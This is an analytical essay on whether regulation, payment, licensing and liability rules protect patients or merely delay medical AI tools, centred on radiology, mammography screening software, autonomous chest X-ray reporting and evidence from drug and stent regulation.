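| United States, AI alone | One | None | Federal mammography law, then the FDA |

In Europe, the certificate came first, so the people who write screening guidelines have an actual product to consider. The United States lacks that starting point. The law bars American clinics from using software that clears mammograms on its own, so companies have little reason to pay for an American trial of it. Without such a trial, Congress has little reason to change the law.

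## Do these rules protect patients or only delay useful tools?

American law requires a physician to interpret every mammogram. The rule prevents software from clearing women on its own, whether or not the software is reliable. Hospital executives who want to change the rule see it as a delay, while many radiologists see it as protection. Settling the argument over this or any other restriction requires a definition of safety oversight that a rule could fail to meet.

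### Four tests of a safety rule

A gate works as safety oversight to the extent that it passes four tests:

- Selection: it stops worse tools more often than better ones.
- Information: it produces knowledge about the tool that nobody would otherwise have.
- Monitoring: it keeps someone watching after use begins.
- Balance: the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it postpones.

A rule that meets none of the four criteria only causes delay. Suppose a state made every company wait two years before selling its software and tested nothing in the meantime. The rule would hold back good and bad programs alike, nobody would learn anything from the wait, and nobody would check the software afterwards. The wait would also hurt patients overall, unless the average program did more harm than good.

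In practice, a rule usually passes some tests and fails others. The most important test is whether the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays or blocks. This is also the hardest to measure, because the harm never happened and nobody received the benefits.

### Admitting bad products and holding back good ones

A regulator can approve a bad product (a type I error) or hold back a good one (a type II error). *Drug Evaluations* argues that American drug testing puts enormous stress on avoiding type I errors and largely ignores type II errors. The likely reason is that a patient harmed by a bad drug can complain to a newspaper or a senator, while a patient whom a drug still under review would have saved usually never finds out. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, from a website critical of the agency, names AIDS patients as the main exception, because they were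 organised and vocal.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the second error. Before 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. A 1962 law also required proof that the drug worked and removed the time limit. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model, based mainly on the size of the drug market, to the earlier years. It predicted about 41 new compounds a year for the later ones, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

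Peltzman thought that most of the new drugs that the law prevented would have been useful, because demand for new drugs held up as doctors gained experience with them. He estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He concluded that the law had much the same effect as an arbitrary quota on new drugs, because it failed to separate useful drugs from useless ones.

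Some of his own figures are more favorable to the law. From the AMA's published drug evaluations, he listed every drug that might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper one. The list included 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960–62 (20%) and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). If those shares applied to all new compounds, the number of doubtful drugs fell from about eight a year to one and a half, or by 81%, while the number of sound ones fell by 56%. The law would then have been selective, though it would also have kept many sound drugs off the market. The difference between the two shares is only of borderline statistical significance.

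Peltzman's method also assumes that buyers find out what works. But radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2008, a year after a large study found no benefit. When an insurer pays and neither doctor nor patient can see whether a product helps, steady demand is weak evidence of value. The paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered separately, so his estimate omits some of the benefit that stricter testing was meant to provide.

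Later research supports a narrower version of his complaint. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that the laws behind these fees made consumers better off by $5 billion to $19 billion. Part of the earlier delay was probably time spent waiting for a reviewer, which produced no new information about the drugs.

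### How the four gates do

| Gate | Selection | Information | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Fair: reviewers found testing problems in every submission they later cleared under one product code | Some on accuracy, little on patients' health | Weak: recalls catch crashes but rarely missed tumours |
| Payment | Good when the AMA asks for published studies, absent when Congress set the CAD fee | Some, since a company that wants a permanent code has a reason to run studies | Weak: the CAD fee lasted ten years after the first large negative study |
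| Licence | None among autonomous tools, because it bars nearly all of them | Only through pilots such as Utah's | Real for doctors, but for software only in pilots |
| Liability | Poor: fear of a jury pushes doctors to accept warnings from good and bad tools alike | Little, because courts have decided few cases | Weak: fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence claim |

The balance between protection and delay depends on the tool. An ordinary 510(k) review takes less than six months, and catching a modest number of faulty products would justify that short delay. The greater harm may be that companies never build some products because they need a separate approval for each condition. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Premature Autopsy* that each approval can cost more than $1 million. He thinks separate approvals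 may be prudent for now but make the tools much less useful.

Refusing to pay for a tool delays less of its benefit than banning it, because hospitals can still buy it. Refusing to pay for CAD would have saved insurers and patients up to $400 million a year, and later evidence suggests that patients would have lost almost no benefit.

Licensing rules come closest to only delaying useful tools when they bar software from acting alone. The federal mammography rule bars good and bad programs alike, and it discourages the trials that would tell them apart. The rule did no harm while no software could read mammograms alone, but the harm has grown as the software has improved.

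### The argument that the gates only delay

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York's public hospitals, wanted the state to let AI read images without a radiologist. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, told the same panel that it "would be a game-changer", according to Radiology Business. Their argument holds only if the tool helps patients, the requirement for a radiologist is what keeps it from them, and nothing more would be learned by waiting. If all three are true, the requirement harms patients' health and has no benefit.

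The claim that the tool helps is strongest in breast screening, where the MASAI trial supports it. But every mammogram in that trial was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial didn't test what Katz proposed.

For most other tools, the evidence is much thinner. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, of which 76% tested the software only on old patient records and four reported on deaths. CAD also looked good on stored images, so results like these don't yet show whether the tools help patients.

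### Why hospitals are slow to use tools the law allows

One test of whether these rules hold tools back is how much radiologists use the AI products that are already legal. Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, reported that about 30% of American radiologists used AI in their routine work in 2025. Rishi Seth, writing in AuntMinnie, put the share who use it in some capacity at roughly half. The two figures are compatible if many radiologists use AI only occasionally.

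In a 2025 article for Works in Progress, Deena Mousa, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, attributed the slow uptake of AI in radiology partly to regulation and insurance. She gave at least as much weight to how the tools perform and how radiologists spend their time.

Accuracy often falls, by as much as 20 percentage points, when a program moves to a new hospital. Scanners and patients differ, and the training images are often cleaner than real ones. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the scan. Developers often don't find such problems before approval. Among products that reported their number of test sites in 2024, 38% had used data from a single hospital.

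The hospital then has to do some of the testing itself. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a Singapore clinic that used software to sort chest X-rays and lowered the score that triggers a warning from 0.15 to 0.10 so that the program would miss fewer abnormal images. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* summarises seven studies of hospitals that installed AI software. Installation took 6.3 months on average, and at 71% of the sites the program didn't work with the hospital's image archive. Every hospital also found the software less accurate than the published results, by 5% to 31% on a standard measure of how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones.

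The tools also cover little of a radiologist's work. Mousa found that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans. Wachter describes a demonstration in which software found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because the company had trained it only on the first bone. A radiologist has to check the whole image.

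How much time AI could save depends on how much of the day radiologists spend reading scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Her critics think this figure is too low for a typical radiologist today. One reader pointed out that the study counted meals and personal time, and that much of the remaining time went to teaching or procedures that many radiologists never do. Another, commenting on Understanding AI, noted that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. The critics are probably right about remote radiologists. If software halved reading time, a radiologist who reads for 36% of the day would save 18% of the day, while one who reads for 80% would save 40%.

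Hospitals may use the time AI saves to scan more people. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and the hospital laid nobody off. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008. Faster reports made doctors more willing to order scans, though better scanners and an ageing population must explain some of the rise. If AI made radiologists 50% faster and doctors ordered 60% more scans, hospitals would need about 7% more radiologists. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, and Knowable Magazine reports that the radiology workforce should grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

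Some radiologists also find that AI adds to their work. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that he has to make more decisions every day because of AI. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists had a positive view of AI tools, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met their expectations.

Nobody has measured how much of the lag each cause explains. The closest attempt is *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, which counted 56 barriers as one radiology department prepared to install a system. Organisational problems, such as poor training and planning, made up 46% and technical ones 21%. Another 12% were concerns among the staff who would use it, mostly about who would be legally accountable. The count doesn't measure how serious each barrier was. The system had already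 passed the regulator, so the study couldn't detect tools that the rules had blocked.

*Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, an online essay, argues that Mousa understates the legal barriers. In its random sample of ten AI radiology products, patients could not legally use any without a professional. Only one had a billing code, which clinics could use only alongside human work. Patient access is partly the wrong test, since few patients want to read their own scans. A better test is whether a hospital could send a scan to a software company and skip the radiologist. For nearly all American products it couldn't, so the essay's conclusion holds, although one reason for the ban is that most of these tools aren't good enough to work alone.

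The causes also overlap. Tools are narrow partly because each new finding can need its own clearance, and hospitals plan badly for software that brings in no money. Faster approval alone would probably change little for assistive AI. In the United States, though, a hospital that solved every other problem still couldn't use autonomous AI without approval.

### Autonomous chest X-ray reading in Europe

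In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Vara received its certificate for mammograms four years later.

A few clinics let ChestLink report healthy X-rays without a radiologist. Kaunas City Polyclinic, which does 110,000 chest exams a year, installed it for routine health checks on employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Oxipit says that at one clinic the software reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays on its own. Other customers have been more careful. In a Norwegian pilot that began in 2025, ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists, and a German medical centre chose what Oxipit calls semi-autonomous reporting. In March 2026, the Swedish imaging company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit. *Sectra Acquires AI Radiology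 Startup Oxipit to Scale Autonomous Diagnostic Imaging* (Pennic, 2026) still described most radiology AI as a "co-pilot".

One reason for the slow uptake is that software set to miss very few abnormal X-rays can clear only a minority of images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that software can reach a sensitivity above 99%, but its specificity then falls to between 28% and 67%. A Dutch hospital described in *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology* found that about 45% of its chest X-rays were normal. At that rate, the software would clear between 126 and 302 of every 1,000 X-rays, and radiologists would still have to read about 700 or more. Oxipit says ChestLink can automate up to 40% of the work, but the Dutch hospital's own software could handle only about 20% of its normal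 X-rays, or 9% of the total. Normal images are also usually the quickest to read, so the share of time saved is even smaller.

The other reason is that a tool that meets one requirement still faces others. Nash and colleagues explain that Britain's radiation rules currently require a human operator to sign every report, so British hospitals can't use ChestLink alone despite its certificate. Data protection law would also let patients refuse a fully automated diagnosis. Few patients seem to want one. In a British survey, 80% supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

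This caution makes British patients wait longer. About 330,000 X-rays had been waiting more than 30 days for a report, and the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. If software cleared even 13% of the backlog the same day, radiologists could reach the abnormal images sooner. But a patient whose X-ray is correctly reported as normal may still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Software that analyses only the image would have no basis for suggesting the scan.

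### What a wait can teach

The best evidence against the remaining premise, that nothing is learned by waiting, comes from coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. From 2004 to 2013, Europe required manufacturers to show that a stent was safe, while the United States also required evidence that it worked, usually from a large trial. Grennan and Town (2020) compared the two markets in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*.

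| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Arrival of a stent sold in both markets | 10 months earlier | Later |
| Devices with a published trial | 20% (sold only in Europe) | 85% |
| Average patients per published trial | 280 (sold only in Europe) | 1,313 |

European doctors had more stents to choose from than American doctors, and got them sooner. Grennan and Town studied what the American trials added by following stents on sale in Europe while some of them were still in trials for the FDA. Doctors' use of the stents in trials rose and became steadier over time, as it would if they were learning which ones worked. Neither happened with the other stents. Doctors implanted those for years and learned practically nothing, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later outcome.

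Grennan and Town estimated that Europe would have done best with stent trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than it required, about the American standard. Their result covers one product in one decade. Both markets already checked safety, so it doesn't show what would happen with no testing. But medical AI has the same weakness as European stents, since hospitals rarely link a program's output to later diagnoses.

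Delaying a medical tool produces evidence only if someone studies the tool in the meantime. Most AI devices reach the market without a study of their effect on patients' health, so for them the rules do little more than cause delay. American women waiting for software that can clear mammograms without a radiologist can at least benefit from European trials, much as Europeans benefited from the stent trials the FDA required. Grennan and Town calculated that Europeans would have been 6.4% worse off if the United States had tested stents as little as Europe did.

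Strict approval rules could also increase the use of good products, the opposite of what Peltzman's account suggests. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models a company that knows slightly more about its product than the regulator does, and a regulator with higher standards than the company's. The company therefore runs experiments that it would otherwise have skipped. Buyers then know more about the products on sale, so they are more willing to try them and quicker to switch to better ones. In the model, this happens even if the regulator improves quality very little.

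The model fits the stents well, since European doctors used more of those that were in trials. It is less convincing for medical AI. Epic's first sepsis tool spread to hundreds of hospitals without approval. CAD had the FDA's strictest approval, but doctors' resulting confidence in it was misplaced. Approval creates useful confidence only when the regulator has tested what buyers care about. The model also leaves out some of the costs of regulation, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, so we can't conclude from it that requiring approval is worthwhile.

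### When a two-year wait pays off

In a simplified example, a screening programme can adopt a new mammography tool now or wait two years for a trial that will show whether it works. The tool has probability q of being like CAD and 1 − q of being like MASAI's system.

Suppose a bad tool performs like CAD at the seven clinics in Fenton's 2007 study, finding no extra cancers and causing 31 extra callbacks per 1,000 women. A good tool performs like the one in MASAI, finding 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women with no meaningful change in callbacks. If the programme would accept 50 extra callbacks to find one more cancer, each year of using the good tool is as valuable as avoiding 70 callbacks per 1,000 women (1.4 × 50), while each year of using the bad tool adds 31.

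If the programme waits and the tool is good, it loses two years of benefit, or 140. If it adopts at once and the tool is bad, it loses 31 for every year until someone withdraws the tool. Let T be that number of years. Waiting pays off when

q × 31 × T > (1 − q) × 140.

If clinics drop a bad tool after two years (T = 2), waiting is better only when q is above 69%, so the programme would have to be fairly sure that the tool was useless. But Medicare paid a separate fee for CAD for almost 16 years. With T at 16, waiting is better when q is above 22%.

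The answer also depends on how many callbacks are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Before CAD, the seven clinics called back about 24 women for each cancer they found, which is a low estimate of how many callbacks they would accept to find another.

| Callbacks accepted per extra cancer | Wait if q is above (bad tool dropped after 2 years) | Wait if q is above (bad tool used for 16 years) |
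|---|---|---|
| 24 | 52% | 12% |
| 50 | 69% | 22% |
| 100 | 82% | 36% |

In every row, how long a bad tool stays in use changes the answer more than the value placed on a cancer does. This is the main argument for being strict at the start when a payment will be hard to withdraw later.

Several factors left out of the calculation would change these thresholds. Lehman's 2015 study found no extra callbacks with CAD, so the harm may be smaller, and halving it raises the middle threshold from 22% to 36%. Some of the extra cancers in MASAI may be overdiagnosed, in which case waiting would lose less benefit, but counting the time that AI saves radiologists would increase the loss. A two-year wait is also optimistic. About two years after it began, MASAI published its first results on cancers found, but its results on interval cancers took nearly five. A five-year wait would raise the 22% threshold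 to 41%.

Nobody has a good estimate of q for medical AI. It must vary a lot between a new version of a proven product and a program that predicts something no one has predicted before, so one waiting period for all tools would be wrong for most of them.

### Getting access and evidence together

A programme can provide some access while it gathers evidence, although the calculation treats the two as alternatives. If it gives the tool to a random half of the women during the two-year trial, it loses only half the benefit of a good tool. The threshold then falls from 22% to 13%, so a trial is worthwhile even for a tool that will probably work. Sweden used this design in the MASAI trial.

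Another approach is to give software autonomy in stages. *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes how hospitals introduce Oxipit's ChestLink. The software first runs on the hospital's old X-rays to show what share it can safely handle. It then writes reports that radiologists and the company's own medical staff check, and it reports alone only after that stage. Utah's prescription pilots have similar phases. The stages help identify suitable cases and show how the software performs, but monitoring can lapse once it works alone. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists keep reading a random selection of the X-rays that software has cleared.

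Payment could change how long a bad tool stays in use, which is the most important number in the calculation. Suppose an insurer pays for a tool from the first day, but the fee ends after four years unless a trial has shown a benefit. Setting T to 4 raises the threshold from 22% to 53%, so the insurer could reasonably pay for any tool more likely to work than not. Hospitals that depend on the money will lobby to keep it, so the safest design is for the fee to expire unless someone acts to renew it.

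Other payment schemes aim to improve efficiency. *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, from McGill University's Delve, suggests contracts in which the vendor's charge per scan falls over time and insurers share the savings. It also suggests paying radiologists more for scans on which the software is uncertain. Falling charges would weaken the incentive to run software on every scan. Extra pay for uncertain scans is riskier, since a practice would earn more from a program that was unsure more often.

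Liability rules could also reward testing. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes from a theoretical model that the law should shield an activity from liability if it greatly benefits other people, and use liability to discourage excessive experiments if those benefits are small. By that reasoning, a hospital that tests autonomous software and publishes the results has a better claim to protection than one that only uses it, because other hospitals can learn from the test.

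Better monitoring could bring a large gain. Grennan and Town estimated that if doctors had learned as much from data collected after a stent went on sale as they did from trials, at no extra cost, patients and manufacturers together would have been 15% to 18% better off. That is an upper limit, because good monitoring always costs money. Medical AI has an advantage over stents here, because software can store every answer it gives, and a hospital could compare those answers with later diagnoses.

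### Other licensed work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will take decades to spread wherever errors have serious consequences. They say safety limits how fast it spreads, citing Epic's sepsis model among their examples, and that regulation, such as the FDA's supervision of devices, often enforces that limit. They also compare AI with electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

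Radiology supports much of this, particularly the part about reorganising work. But computer-aided detection (CAD) and Epic's model, both safety-critical, spread widely within a few years even though neither worked well, so patients can't rely on slow diffusion to protect them.

The medical case applies better to some jobs than others. According to *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, radiologists are protected because the law forbids customers to hire anyone else, payers still have to pay for human work, and whoever replaces them is likely to be sued. Translators and most programmers have none of these protections. Lawyers, pharmacists and structural engineers have some of them, so what happens in hospitals is a better guide to their future than to that of office work in general.

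Licensed jobs also differ in how soon mistakes come to light. If software misstates a precedent in a court filing, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find the error within weeks. If it approves a weak beam, the building may stand for 20 years before heavy snow makes it collapse. In the waiting calculation, T would be short for the court filing and long for the beam. Trying the tool first and correcting it later is therefore more defensible in law than in engineering. A missed cancer is more like the weak beam, because it can take years to surface.
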